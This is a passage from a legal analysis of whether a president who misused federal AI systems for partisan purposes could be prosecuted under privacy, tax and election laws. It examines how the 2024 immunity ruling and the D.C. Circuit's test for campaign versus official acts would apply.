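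In June 2026, Sooknanan held that these exchanges were illegal disclosures and set the new system aside. She reasoned that a Social Security number that an agency keeps with a name is a record, and that the agency had collected its data to run benefits and check work authorisation, not to verify voters. The agencies had also started the new exchanges in May 2025 but did not publish their notices until October and November.

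The appeals court refused to suspend her ruling in September. Judge Gregory Katsas dissented, arguing that SAVE was returning information about people the states had already identified, not giving the states Social Security numbers (Smith, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Keeps SAVE Block Amid Clashing Court Orders*). That argument would matter if a party supplied its own list of names and asked only for a yes or no on each. Under Sooknanan's reading of "disclose", the answers would still be disclosures.

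The Supreme Court suspended the ruling three weeks later in an unsigned opinion, *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026). The majority relied on a 1996 immigration law, 8 U.S.C. 1373, under which nobody may restrict government bodies from sending DHS information about a person's citizenship or immigration status, "notwithstanding any other provision" of law. The Court concluded that this probably overrides both the Privacy Act and the Social Security Act. Justice Jackson argued in dissent that the 1996 law restrains officials and agencies and does not displace other statutes.

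The order is preliminary and limited. Section 1373 does not mention income, benefits or party loyalty, and a political party is not a government body, so the order would not protect someone who gave a campaign the results of a lawful citizenship check. But it does make the earlier steps harder to prosecute. A prosecutor must prove that the defendant knew the disclosure was illegal, and the Supreme Court has now said that disclosures a judge called plainly unlawful were probably lawful.

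The Justice Department's own collection of voter data is also in dispute. The department demanded complete voter rolls from 49 states and Washington, D.C., and at least 18 states complied, according to *Federal judge shuts down Trump DOJ's nationwide voter roll crusade* (Rivas, 2026). The department gave rolls to DHS to run through SAVE. States in the programme agreed to remove voters within 45 days if the department flagged them as ineligible.

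Sooknanan struck down the whole policy on October 9, 2026. The department had argued that an existing records notice covered the voter rolls because everyone on them could be the "subject" of a voter fraud investigation. Rivas reported that she called this argument "nonsensical". If a court accepted it, an official could put every voter in a law enforcement file by announcing an investigation of the electorate.

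On November 2 the judge refused to suspend that decision during the government's appeal. In her opinion in *Common Cause v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Sooknanan (2026) notes that OLC had approved the policy in advance. Officials who relied in good faith on such advice would have a strong defence to a charge of knowing wrongdoing, even if the advice was wrong.

Most other courts have also rejected the department's demands. The Sixth Circuit was the first appeals court to rule, siding with Michigan in June 2026 (CBS News, *Appeals court rejects Trump administration's effort to get Michigan's sensitive voter information*, 2026). By August, 21 judges had ruled against the requests (NOTUS, *D.C. Wins Fight Against Trump Administration Over Voter Rolls*). A Massachusetts judge also held that the Privacy Act limits data sharing under a March 2026 executive order on citizen voter lists (*Notice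 of supplemental authority* in the Common Cause case, 2026). These are all civil cases about what agencies may do, and none decided whether an official had acted with criminal intent.

### The matching and file-search orders

Participants in the matching order face the greatest criminal risk if it includes tax files. An IRS employee who knowingly sends returns to another agency for party work commits a felony under section 7213, and staff at that agency who examine them risk a charge under section 7213A. Both crimes could be complete before the party receives anything. Using Social Security numbers to join the files could add a charge under section 408(a)(8). The immigration files have weaker protection, mostly from the Privacy Act and its $5,000 fine.

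The defence also depends on the purpose of the list. If staff used citizenship data to list registrations to challenge, the list would resemble the SAVE programme, and the defence could cite section 1373 for everything done before the list left the government. The defence would have no similar argument for a list of likely supporters.

Charging the president requires another step, because most of these offences cover federal staff. Section 2 of Title 18 treats anyone who commands a crime, or wilfully causes someone else to commit the forbidden act, as having committed it, so a prosecutor could argue that a president who ordered a disclosure is guilty of it. The president's lawyers would invoke the clear statement rule, but no constitutional power of the presidency depends on giving tax files to a political party.

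The file-search order is again much harder to charge. The Privacy Act treats the FBI and federal prosecutors as one agency because they belong to the same department, and prosecutors ordinarily need evidence of crimes to do their jobs. If the search stays within the department's own files, there may be no illegal disclosure. The Act lets agencies exempt criminal investigative files from many of its rules, but not from section 552a(e)(7). Keeping a file on an opponent's speeches and supporters might therefore be illegal unless the file was pertinent to an authorised investigation, but it would not be a crime.

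Searching beyond those files is riskier. Federal investigators generally need a court order to get a person's tax return for a non-tax case, so an agent who opened the opponent's return without one could face a charge under section 7213A. If the president asked the IRS to audit the opponent, section 7217 would apply directly. Listening to the opponent's calls without a court order would normally violate the Wiretap Act or FISA.

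### How often prosecutors bring these cases

Privacy Act prosecutions are very rare. The Department of Justice lists "at least two" for unlawful disclosure in nearly half a century. One defendant pleaded guilty in 1976. A judge acquitted the other, in *United States v. Trabert* (1997), because even gross negligence did not amount to wilful disclosure. An encyclopedia entry from Salem Press counts more than a dozen prosecutions under the Act, mostly of people with a commercial motive. The higher figure may include guilty pleas that produced no published opinion, but it would still mean fewer than one case every three years.

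Tax cases are more common and can bring substantial prison sentences. Charles Littlejohn, an IRS contractor, leaked Donald Trump's tax records to the New York Times and those of thousands of wealthy people to ProPublica. He pleaded guilty to one count under section 7213, and in January 2024 a judge gave him the maximum sentence of five years. Prosecutors have also charged IRS employees with viewing taxpayer files without authorization. No prosecution under section 7217 is publicly known, and there is very little case law on the census and FISA offences.

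The 2025 events at Social Security have led to no publicly known criminal charges. In March 2026, the House Oversight Democrats wrote that the agency's inspector general had confirmed an investigation into later whistleblower allegations, and they asked for it to cover the earlier ones too.

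## What the 2024 immunity ruling protects

A former president charged with misusing a federal AI system would probably claim immunity and ask a court to dismiss the case before trial. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. United States* (2024), the strength of that claim depends largely on which presidential power the former president used. An order to the Justice Department may therefore have stronger protection than a similar order to the Social Security Administration.

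### The charges and the ruling

In August 2023 a federal grand jury indicted Donald Trump on four counts over his attempts to stay in office after he lost the 2020 election. The counts were conspiracy to defraud the United States, conspiracy to obstruct an official proceeding (Congress's count of the electoral votes on January 6, 2021), obstruction of that proceeding, and conspiracy against rights. According to the indictment, Trump and his co-conspirators pressed state officials to change the results, organised false slates of electors, tried to get the Justice Department to back false claims of fraud, and pushed Vice President Mike Pence to alter the outcome. When a crowd attacked the Capitol, Trump and his co-conspirators allegedly used the disruption to seek more delay.

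Trump argued that presidents have absolute immunity for all official acts. Two lower courts held that former presidents have no immunity from federal prosecution, so neither decided which of the alleged acts were official. On July 1, 2024, the Supreme Court set aside the appeals court's judgment by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, divided a president's conduct into three classes.

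| Conduct | Immunity | How the Court applied it to Trump |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a core power | Absolute | Covered his talks with Justice Department officials |
| Other official acts | At least presumptive | Covered his pressure on Pence over the vote count |
| Unofficial acts | None | Left the trial court to decide whether any of the remaining acts were unofficial |

A president has absolute immunity for using core powers because Congress cannot regulate those powers. Roberts used pardons as an example. After the Civil War, Congress tried to limit the effect of presidential pardons on former rebels' claims to their property, and the Court struck the law down. Roberts reasoned that if Congress cannot restrict a power directly, it cannot restrict that power with a criminal statute either.

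Official acts include anything "not manifestly or palpably beyond" the president's authority. To prosecute an official act that does not involve a core power, the government must show that the charge creates no "dangers of intrusion" on the executive branch's authority or work. The Court did not decide whether immunity for all official acts should be absolute, so even that showing may not be enough in a later case.

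A court may not treat an act as unofficial because of the president's motive, or because the act allegedly broke a general law. Roberts took both rules from *Nixon v. Fitzgerald*, the 1982 case on civil damages. An Air Force employee had sued Richard Nixon, claiming that he had lost his job in retaliation. The Air Force said it had reorganised to become more efficient. The Court refused to examine Nixon's motives. It also rejected the argument that the dismissal fell outside Nixon's duties because it violated federal statutes. It reasoned that otherwise any allegation of illegality could put a president on trial.

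Under these rules, a prosecutor cannot show that an order to search government files was unofficial by proving that the president wanted to win an election or that the search violated the Privacy Act. The prosecutor has to rely on outward facts, such as who received the results.

### The arguments for and against immunity

Roberts mainly worried that fear of prison would make presidents too cautious. The Court had already given them immunity from damages so that they could act boldly, and he considered a criminal trial a much greater deterrent than a lawsuit. He also warned that each new administration might prosecute the last. Nearly every president faces criticism for failing to enforce some law, and a hostile prosecutor could call that failure a conspiracy to obstruct the government under section 371.

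Chief Justice Roberts rejected Trump's argument that a president can be prosecuted only after the Senate has convicted him in an impeachment trial. Under that rule, a president who concealed a crime until the end of the term could never face charges. This matters for secret orders to an AI system because Congress might not discover them in time to impeach.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent, which Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson joined, argued that the Constitution gives members of Congress limited immunity but gives presidents none. She cited Alexander Hamilton, who wrote during the ratification debates that a former president would be open to prosecution, and Gerald Ford's 1974 pardon of Nixon, which made sense only if Nixon could have faced charges. She added that presidents had long believed they could be prosecuted after leaving office and had still acted boldly. Roberts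 answered that the historical evidence was fragmentary and that, because nobody had charged a former president before Trump, past practice gave no evidence either way.

Jackson wrote separately about the difference between an immunity and a defence. Officials accused of a crime can already argue in their defence that their duties justified what they did, but a court or jury can reject that argument. A president with immunity does not have to offer a justification.

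In *The Presidential Immunity Decision*, Delahunty and Yoo defend the ruling based on precedent and the nature of the presidency, but they acknowledge more readily than Roberts did that the founding-era evidence against immunity is strong. Their best example is the 2011 drone strike Barack Obama ordered, which killed Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen who supported al Qaeda. A hostile successor might have prosecuted Obama for it. They argue that presidents should be able to make such decisions without fearing prosecution, and that impeachment, congressional investigations, the press and elections still restrain presidents who abuse their power.

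The drone strike shows why a president might need protection when the law is uncertain and lives are at stake. It does little to justify protecting an order to produce party leaflets, because presidents have no need to give such orders boldly. The other restraints also depend on people finding out what the president did. If a president secretly uses government AI to win an election, voters cannot take that into account, so the election becomes a weaker check.

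Whittington (2024), in *Presidential Immunity*, observes that the past offers little guidance on how allowing or barring prosecutions of presidents would work out. Jack Goldsmith thinks critics exaggerate how much the ruling changed. In a passage that Morrison (2025) quotes in *All The President's Men*, Goldsmith argues that a lawless president already had many ways around the criminal law and that the ruling added relatively little.

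### How far core powers extend

The indictment alleged that Trump asked Justice Department officials to open sham investigations of election fraud and to send states a letter making false claims. When the acting attorney general resisted, Trump allegedly threatened to replace him. The Supreme Court held that Trump had absolute immunity for all of this, even if the investigations were shams as alleged. It reasoned that the executive branch alone decides which crimes to investigate and prosecute, and that Congress cannot restrict a president's power to remove an attorney general.

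Many scholars find this part of the ruling the hardest to justify. Roisman (2025) argues in *Trump v. United States and the Separation of Powers* that calling a power "exclusive" does not explain why the president should prevail. Immunity matters only when Congress has the authority to ban something and the president has the authority to do it. Their powers then overlap, so a court needs a reason to prefer one branch, and in Roisman's view Roberts never gave one.

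*Disqualification, Immunity, and the Presidency*, in the Harvard Law Review Forum, points out that Congress already influences prosecutions by funding some kinds of enforcement and not others. The Court had itself accepted that Congress may set an agency's enforcement priorities. *The Half-Originalist Presidency* (2026) similarly objects that absolute immunity would protect a president who removed an official for refusing to help break the law, and that it is unclear why dismissals should have more protection than other official acts.

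Jackson distinguished between having a power and using it by criminal means. In her example, a president may remove an attorney general, but that does not settle whether the president may do it by poisoning him. This distinction, which the majority did not adopt, would leave room for ordinary criminal law even in core areas.

These objections may persuade a later Supreme Court, but a trial judge would have to follow the ruling and decide how far it goes. Roberts connected the power over investigations to the president's constitutional duty to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". Almost everything a federal agency does could count as executing some law. Morrison warns that the reasoning may therefore extend well beyond criminal cases.

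Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined most of the majority opinion, wrote that she did not understand it to make every use of the Take Care power a core power. Her reading would keep the category of core powers fairly small, but it does not bind other judges because five justices joined the whole opinion without that reservation.

### Orders to a federal AI system

No court has decided how to classify a president's order to an AI system. Giving the order to software instead of a human subordinate would probably not change its classification by itself, because Roberts wrote that immunity depends on the function a president performs. A court would ask what the system was doing and where the president got the authority to direct it.

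Absolute immunity applies most clearly when a system helps decide whom to prosecute. Suppose the Justice Department used a model to rank possible targets, and the president told the model to move political opponents to the top. The Court placed the choice of whom to investigate beyond Congress's control. Under the ruling, it would not matter that the president chose the names for partisan reasons or that no human official received the instruction.

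Immunity is less certain when a president uses a military system. Delahunty and Yoo include command of the armed forces among the core powers, but Roberts mentioned it only in a general list of the president's duties. His examples of exclusive power were pardons, dismissals, the recognition of foreign governments, and criminal investigation and prosecution. The Constitution also lets Congress fund the armed forces and make rules for them. Still, a president who directed a military model during an operation would probably have absolute immunity, because choosing how to use forces in the field is close to the core of command.

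A president who used GenAI.mil for party leaflets would have to extend that argument to cover them. The defence would say that directing military staff and equipment counts as military command, whatever they produce. Prosecutors could answer that writing leaflets is not a military task. A court could see that from the leaflets, without asking about motive. Prosecutors could also cite *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) to show that a president does not gain a military power by claiming one. In that case, the Court held that Harry Truman had no authority to seize most of the country's steel mills, although he said the Korean War effort needed the steel. But the claim to absolute immunity gets stronger the more an order resembles ordinary military work, such as analysing intelligence or countering foreign propaganda.

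Presumptive immunity is more likely for a system at a civilian agency such as the Energy Department or the Social Security Administration. Congress created these agencies, funds their computers and sets their programmes' purposes. Much of the president's authority over them therefore comes from statutes, and Roberts wrote that the reasons for absolute immunity do not extend to areas where the president shares authority with Congress. The president's lawyers could still claim absolute immunity under the Take Care duty, since agencies carry out laws. If a court accepted that argument, few official acts would be left for presumptive immunity to cover.

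This classification matters only if the order is official. A president who gives the messaging order may be acting as a party leader, and would then have no immunity, even though federal staff do the work. The same is true of the solo order. If a court found either order official and a civilian agency ran the system, the president would probably have presumptive immunity.

The matching order could fall into different classes of immunity depending on how the president organised it. Giving a party a list of its likely supporters is not part of any core power. But a list of registrations to challenge could look like a search for illegal voting, and Roberts wrote that the Take Care duty includes enforcing federal election laws. If the president had the Justice Department run the match as a fraud investigation, the defence could claim absolute immunity for ordering it. Handing the results to the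 party would be a separate act and much harder to describe as law enforcement.

### Why the file-search order has the most protection

A president who gives the file-search order is directing an investigation, as Trump allegedly did when he asked the Justice Department to look into election fraud. Nothing goes to a campaign, so prosecutors would have no obviously unofficial act to charge. If the attorney general refused and the president threatened to fire him, absolute immunity would cover the threat too.

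Proving that the investigation had no honest basis would not remove the president's immunity. Sotomayor warned that absolute immunity might cover a president who fabricated evidence and insisted that the Justice Department use it in a criminal case. An AI model could make the fabrication much easier by producing false messages or recordings in minutes.

Presidential orders to investigate named people already exist. Morrison gives the example of Chris Krebs, an official in Trump's first administration who had denied that the 2020 election was stolen. In April 2025, Trump directed the attorney general to review Krebs's conduct in government. Morrison thinks it is at least arguable that the 2024 ruling puts such orders beyond the reach of Congress and the courts, even if an investigation is a sham.

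The protection may have limits. The Court's holding concerned the Justice Department, so a president might have only presumptive immunity for a search of files at another agency. A prosecutor could also adapt Jackson's argument to say that the power to choose whom to investigate does not include a power to tap phones without a court order. That limit would be sensible, but the ruling offers little support for it. Trump was charged under ordinary criminal laws, and the Court still held him immune. Morrison thinks this may give presidents a power to commit crimes while enforcing the law, though he doubts that the justices intended it.

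### Whether prosecutors can overcome presumptive immunity

Sotomayor argued that presumptive immunity is absolute in practice. Prosecutors must show that a charge poses no danger of intruding on the executive branch, and she found it hard to imagine the majority accepting that any prosecution over official acts meets that test. Delahunty and Yoo, who support the ruling, also expect the test to be very hard for prosecutors to meet.

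The test is stricter than the one in *Fitzgerald*, the 1982 case it comes from. There, the Court said that judges must weigh the danger of intrusion against the importance of the interest a case would serve. Roberts discussed both when he explained why presidents need immunity, but his test includes only the danger of intrusion. If judges apply the test literally, the seriousness of a crime doesn't make it easier to prosecute.

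The Court's treatment of Trump's talks with Pence is the best evidence that prosecutors can sometimes succeed. The talks were official because the president and vice president were discussing the vice president's duties. But the Court described arguments for each side and left the trial court to decide whether Trump was immune.

In favour of prosecution, Roberts noted that the vice president presides over the vote count as president of the Senate, which is not an executive branch function. Congress has made detailed rules for the count, and the president has no direct part in it. Against prosecution, a president may need the vice president's tie-breaking vote to pass laws and confirm nominees, so prosecuting a president for discussing the vice president's work in the Senate might discourage useful conversations. The prosecution ended after Trump won the 2024 election, before the trial court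 decided between these arguments.

If the presumption were impossible to overcome, the Court would have had little reason to send that question back. Roisman also shows that the Court has applied similarly strict language loosely before. In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), it said it aimed to ensure that Congress "does not interfere" with the president's executive power, but it upheld a law that limited the president's ability to remove a prosecutor. Roisman argues that judges could likewise allow a small intrusion on the presidency if the reason is strong enough.

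Barrett described a more workable method for most official acts outside the core powers. She would ask whether the criminal statute covers the president's conduct, and then whether applying it to those facts would intrude on the executive branch. Her example was Trump's alleged request that the speaker of Arizona's House call the legislature into session. A president has no authority over state legislatures, so she found it hard to see how prosecuting Trump over that request would intrude on executive power.

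Barrett also wrote that courts should give a criminal statute its ordinary meaning in these cases and should not apply the clear statement rule. That would help prosecutors argue that "any person" in section 610 includes a president. The majority did not adopt her approach to statutes, but it agreed with her that a president can appeal an immunity ruling before trial, which could delay even a strong case.

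If a court considers the matching order official but outside the core powers, prosecutors have a reasonable chance of overcoming the president's immunity. Congress has written detailed rules on who may see tax and Social Security files. The president has no constitutional role in giving those files to a political party, and a prosecution for doing so would not prevent any lawful use of them. The defence would answer that presidents run agencies by giving instructions, and that any charge over an instruction might make them hesitate. If that were enough to preserve immunity, Sotomayor would be right, because a president could make the same argument about almost any order to an agency.

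Prosecutors may therefore be able to overcome the presumption of immunity, but they should not expect to do so often. They have the best chance when Congress has regulated the subject closely and the president has no independent role in it.

### A prosecution for requesting a tax audit

Section 7217 of the tax code, which bans presidential audit requests, would be a good test of the ruling. It names the president, but that does not settle whether a president would be immune, because Roberts wrote that Congress cannot criminalise the use of a core power even with a law aimed specifically at the president.

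A prosecutor would first have to show that requesting an audit is not a core power. An ordinary audit is a civil check on how much tax someone owes, and Congress created both the tax and the agency that collects it. But the Court held that deciding which crimes to investigate belongs exclusively to the executive branch, so a president who asked IRS criminal investigators to examine a rival would have a serious claim to absolute immunity.

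Even the civil cases are open to dispute. In 2025 Trump suggested that the IRS should look into revoking the tax-exempt status of universities and other nonprofits he opposed. Morrison thinks the ruling's account of exclusive power arguably covers that too.

If a court decided that an audit request had only presumptive immunity, prosecutors could use some of the arguments from the Pence example. Congress has regulated tax administration in great detail and has deliberately kept the president out of decisions about individual audits. Section 7217 also leaves presidents free to set general priorities, such as more audits of large companies, so it interferes little with their management of the IRS. The main difference between the two examples favours the defence, because auditing taxpayers is an executive branch function and the president supervises the people who do it.

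Congress has addressed the president's conduct directly, which should help prosecutors. In *Fitzgerald*, the Court stressed that Congress had not expressly made presidents liable for damages, which left open whether such a law would change the result. *Disqualification, Immunity, and the Presidency* argues that Roberts gave Congress's views no role in deciding when prosecutors can overcome the presumption of immunity. This is slightly overstated, since he counted Congress's rules for the electoral vote among the arguments for prosecuting Trump, but he did not say how much weight such rules should have.

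A court would probably allow a president to be tried under section 7217 for requesting an audit of a single political opponent if it weighed the interests on both sides, but probably not if it required that the trial pose no danger at all of intrusion on the executive branch. No other statute in this area gives prosecutors a much better argument, so if that charge failed, few charges over a president's official acts would be likely to succeed.

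### The ruling as an argument for wider presidential power

So far the ruling has mattered more in disputes over how presidents govern than in criminal trials. Goldsmith predicted this in a lecture a few months after the decision, arguing that its discussion of exclusive powers was more important than its holding on immunity. Goldsmith's *The President's Favorite Decision* (2025) describes the ruling as a sword for the executive branch more than a shield for the president. *Power and Immunity in Youngstown and Trump v. United States* (2026) argues that the ruling's effect on presidential power is far more important than its effect on Trump's prosecution.

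The argument for wider power is that Congress cannot punish a president for using a core power because it cannot regulate that power at all. A statute limiting the same power would then be invalid even if it carried no criminal penalty. Morrison reports that the Trump administration began citing the ruling within months of returning to office, in lawsuits over a range of its actions.

Dismissals are the clearest example. Roberts described the power to remove executive officials as exclusive, although he acknowledged two exceptions from earlier cases. *Disqualification, Immunity, and the Presidency* describes that language as an influence on Trump's unprecedented claims of removal power early in his second term. It also connects the ruling's treatment of prosecutions to the Justice Department's attempt to drop its case against Eric Adams, then mayor of New York, to advance the president's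 immigration policy.

In December 2025, the Supreme Court heard arguments in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the president's dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission. The justices and lawyers discussed at length what makes a presidential power "conclusive and preclusive", the phrase Roberts had used for core powers in the immunity ruling. Blackman (2025), in *Trump v. Slaughter was Trump v. United States Redux*, writes that he had been unsure where that ruling would fit in constitutional law, since another indictment of a former president for acts in office seemed unlikely, but that he found an answer in the removal case.

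A president could make the same argument about control of a federal AI system. Suppose Congress required an independent official to approve any search of investigative files for a candidate's name. The president could claim that the requirement interferes with an exclusive power to direct investigations, and could ask a court to strike it down before anyone had misused the system. The claim would be much weaker against a similar rule for Social Security files, unless courts treat the execution of all federal law as a core power.

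## Telling a campaign act from an official act

Presidents have no immunity for unofficial acts, so a prosecutor who can show that a president gave an order as a candidate does not have to argue over core powers or presumptive immunity. The most detailed test for telling campaign acts from official ones comes from civil lawsuits over the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol. Police officers and members of Congress sued Donald Trump for damages, partly under an 1871 law against conspiring to keep federal officials from their duties by force, intimidation or threat. Joseph Sellers, a lawyer for some of the plaintiffs, said in an interview with Tao (2026) in *The Rule of Law* that the law is rarely used.

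### The test in Blassingame v. Trump

Trump asked the courts to dismiss the lawsuits because presidents are immune from damages for official acts. In *Blassingame v. Trump* (2023), a unanimous D.C. Circuit panel refused. It reasoned that the presidency as an institution has no interest in who holds it next, so a president who runs for a second term does so as an office-seeker, like any challenger. The panel's examples of unofficial acts were attending a private fundraiser, hiring or firing campaign staff, making a political advertisement, and speaking at a rally that the campaign organised and paid for.

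The panel rejected Trump's argument that a president who speaks about matters of public concern always acts officially, because candidates also discuss such matters when they accept a party's nomination. Trump also claimed that he was carrying out the duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed. The panel answered that invoking this duty does not settle whether an act was official, because a president can urge Congress to do its job in a campaign advertisement as well as in the State of the Union address.

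Courts have to look at an act's objective context, not the president's motive, so a president who signs a popular bill in October to win votes is still acting officially. The words of a speech can confirm what the context suggests, but they are secondary. The president has to prove immunity, but only needs to show that the act can reasonably be understood as official, and courts resolve unclear cases in the president's favor. A court must deny immunity when the only reasonable way to understand the act is as campaign activity.

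The main signs are who organised, promoted and paid for an activity. The panel also looked at who attended and how the executive branch itself treated the event. It gave the "Salute to America" on July 4, 2019 as an example. Trump was already a declared candidate when he spoke there, but the government had organised and paid for the event, which strongly suggested that it was official.

### Why the test survived the 2024 ruling

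The lawsuits then went back to Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, and the two sides gathered evidence about immunity during 2024. Trump asked for summary judgment, which lets a judge decide an issue without a trial if the important facts are not in real dispute. He had to show that the undisputed facts entitled him to immunity, and Mehta had to read any conflicting evidence in the plaintiffs' favour. Mehta ruled on March 31, 2026, in *Lee v. Trump*.

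Trump argued that *Trump v. United States* had replaced the D.C. Circuit's test with one based on content. He said the Supreme Court had treated his talks with Justice Department officials and Vice President Pence as official because of their subject. Mehta found that the Supreme Court had not effectively overruled the D.C. Circuit, so as a trial judge he still had to follow its test. He reasoned that the talks were official mainly because of who took part and what their constitutional duties were, which are matters of context.

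Mehta also pointed out that the Supreme Court had told lower courts to examine the "content, form, and context" of a president's speech. He saw no difference between that instruction and the D.C. Circuit's test. The justices had left the trial court to decide whether Trump's January 6 speech was official, rather than declare it official because part of it addressed Pence's duties. They had also mentioned who organised the rally as a relevant fact.

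This reasoning is persuasive, but it comes from a civil case. The D.C. Circuit expressly left criminal immunity open in *Blassingame*, and the Supreme Court did not clearly say which side in a criminal trial must prove whether an act was official. If prosecutors have that burden, thin evidence about context would hurt them, whereas in Mehta's court it mostly hurt Trump.

### The speech on January 6

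Trump spoke at the Save America Rally on the Ellipse, a park south of the White House. Mehta checked the rally for the signs the D.C. Circuit had found in the Salute to America.

| Sign | Salute to America, 2019 | Save America Rally, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers | White House and Interior Department officials | Women for America First, a private group, with many former campaign staff and consultants |
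| Money | National Park Service and Defense Department resources | Private donors, one of whom covered more than $2.1 million; the campaign paid for some equipment |
| Promotion | National Park Service and White House channels | The organisers, the campaign and Trump's personal account |
| Other participants | Several government officials | One congressman, Trump's relatives and people linked to the campaign |
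| Publication afterwards | White House website | Campaign accounts |

The White House's one material contribution was an email in which a deputy chief of staff asked the interior secretary to waive a rule so that the stage could stand directly in front of the White House. Trump also said that White House staff had vetted the speech as an official communication, but witnesses explained that staff reviewed political speeches the same way.

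The evidence did not support the plaintiffs' early allegation that the campaign had organised and funded the rally. Mehta held that this did not make the speech official, because presidents also campaign at party conventions and other political events that their own committees do not run. Since the campaign had helped and the government's role was negligible, he concluded that Trump could reasonably be seen only as an office-seeker.

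### The Georgia call and Trump's other acts

Mehta went through Trump's conduct act by act, because plaintiffs cannot base a claim on an official act. He held that Trump's call to Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, on January 2, 2021, was unofficial. Trump pressed Raffensperger over the state's result and talked about finding the votes he needed. White House chief of staff Mark Meadows was on the call, which might suggest government business, but the other three people on Trump's side were campaign lawyers.

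He came to the opposite conclusion about a November 2020 meeting at which Trump urged Michigan legislators to "do the right thing". The only evidence of context was that they met in the Oval Office. That left the case unclear, so Trump had immunity. Trump's calls to officials in Pennsylvania and Michigan were not immune because he offered no evidence about their context.

The plaintiffs also alleged that Trump had told Justice Department officials to pursue baseless fraud claims. Mehta treated those discussions as official because the Supreme Court had already done so, and he did not examine who would benefit politically. The plaintiffs cannot use the discussions to prove their case. The office-seeker test is therefore unlikely to help a prosecutor with the file-search order.

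Mehta's ruling on Trump's Twitter account is the closest comparison for an AI account that a president uses for both government and politics. Trump argued that the whole account was official, partly because it used his title and the White House social media director helped him with it. Mehta held that each tweet had to be judged on its own evidence, such as who had drafted or sent it. By the same reasoning, an official login would be weak evidence of whether a particular prompt was official.

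Judge Mehta ruled that two tweets Trump sent after the riot began were official because he was in the White House and his advisers were urging him to respond. In one, sent at 2:24 p.m., Trump said that Pence had lacked courage. The plaintiffs objected that this reasoning would make even a poker game official if government advisers had told the president not to hold it, according to Raw Story's *Trump immunity in question after judge finds tweet 'poured gasoline'* (2026). Mehta stood by his ruling in July 2026 but considered the question close enough for an immediate appeal.

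That objection matters for AI misuse, since campaign advertisements should not become official work just because the White House counsel warned a president not to write them on a federal system. A court could distinguish the tweet, because responding to a riot, unlike writing advertisements, is plainly part of a president's job.

### What is still under appeal

Trump has appealed the immunity ruling. The Justice Department has separately appealed Mehta's refusal to let the United States replace Trump as defendant on some claims (Bloomberg Law's *Trump Seeks Delays in Jan. 6 Civil Suits During Immunity Appeal* (2026)). The department had certified that Trump was acting within the scope of his employment, but Mehta reasoned that winning re-election is not part of a president's job. If the department wins, those claims will fail, because no plaintiff gave the advance notice the law requires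 for a claim against the government.

The department has also told the appeals court that Trump was performing one of his office's "most important functions" in the speech, according to Law360's *DOJ Says Trump's Jan. 6 Speech Was An Official Act*. If the D.C. Circuit or the Supreme Court accepted a content-based test, a president could defend many partisan messages as comments on public issues, regardless of who wrote and paid for them.

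Seven of the eight lawsuits are on hold, a delay that Hoffman (2026) reported in early June in *Trump, Eyeing Supreme Court Appeal, Wins Delay in Ruling*. In the eighth, Judge Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia let the parties keep gathering evidence, but not from Trump. He also allowed an appeal on whether the First Amendment protects the speech. Even if Mehta's immunity ruling stands, Trump can raise immunity again at trial, where he would have to meet a higher standard of proof.

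### The missing Hatch Act warning

Trump's lawyers also relied on the Hatch Act. Two days before the January 6 speech, Trump had spoken at a political rally in Dalton, Georgia. The draft staff circulated for the Dalton speech carried a prominent notice that Hatch Act restrictions applied. Under the notice, junior staff could check the draft only for accuracy, and senior staff could not use official equipment to work on its political message. The draft of the January 6 speech had no such notice, so Trump argued that staff had considered that speech official.

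Mehta agreed that the notice was missing but did not accept that its absence proved the point. Stephen Miller, a senior White House adviser, had told congressional investigators that the speech was like the one in Georgia. A speechwriter had worked on an early draft in Google Docs on a personal device, as the team generally did for political speeches. A deputy White House counsel had received the draft and not objected, but no evidence showed that colleagues would have taken that silence as legal advice.

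When staff attach a Hatch Act notice to a job on a federal AI system, labeling it political, they record that the executive branch did not consider it government work. A missing notice is weaker evidence that the job was official, because staff may have forgotten to add it or may be hiding the job.

The Eleventh Circuit gave the Hatch Act a larger role in *Georgia v. Meadows* in December 2023. Georgia had charged Meadows with crimes related to the 2020 election. He wanted to move the case to federal court, which required him to connect the charged conduct to his federal office (Justia, *The State of Georgia v. Meadows*, 2023). Just Security reported that his lawyers had conceded that the charges concerned "unquestionably political activity". The trial judge, quoted in Public Notice, found that such activity went beyond the outer limits of the chief of staff's office.

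The appeals court agreed, reasoning that the Hatch Act forbids electioneering for a campaign and that campaigning for a candidate is not official conduct. Emptywheel's *11th Circuit Adopts DC Logic* (2023) reproduces the passage. This was the court's second ground for the decision. The first was that only current officers can move their cases to federal court, a rule that the Eleventh Circuit (2024) repeated for Jeffrey Clark, a former Justice Department official.

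The Hatch Act argument works for an aide because the Act limits what the aide may do as part of the job. The Act exempts the president, as The New York Sun's *Warning Signs Flash for Trump as Mark Meadows Suffers a Judicial Wipeout* noted, so the argument does not apply directly to the president. Even if the Act did cover presidents, courts could not treat an act as unofficial just because it was illegal.

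The Eleventh Circuit's other reason does apply to presidents. Like the D.C. Circuit, the court reasoned that the presidency has no institutional interest in who holds it. When Mehta cited *Meadows* on the Georgia call, he relied on the Eleventh Circuit's finding that Meadows had been serving Trump's private interest in election lawsuits, and did not need the Hatch Act.

### When public money makes campaign work look official

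Under the D.C. Circuit's test, the use of public money and government staff suggests that an act is official. This is a problem for prosecutors, because partisan use of a federal AI system always involves public resources. A president who pays a company to write campaign advertisements with a commercial model appears to be acting as a candidate and has usually done nothing wrong. If the president has a federal system write the same advertisements, the misuse of government property gives the defence an argument for immunity.

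Existing authority supports that argument. OLC said in 1979 that payment from public funds suggests an event is official. In *Lindke v. Freed* (2024), a case about officials' social media accounts that Mehta quoted, the Supreme Court said that an official who has government staff make a post will struggle to deny that it was government business. The D.C. Circuit's examples of unofficial acts also include an advertisement that the campaign had "fully funded", and an advertisement written on government computers would not fit that description.

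The problem gets worse as the misuse gets larger. To prove conversion under section 641, prosecutors may need to show that a computing job run for a campaign seriously interfered with the government's own work. But they would prefer to show that the government's part in the job was small in order to defeat immunity. If the job occupied a thousand chips for a week, the interference would be easier to prove, but it would be harder to argue that the government's part was small.

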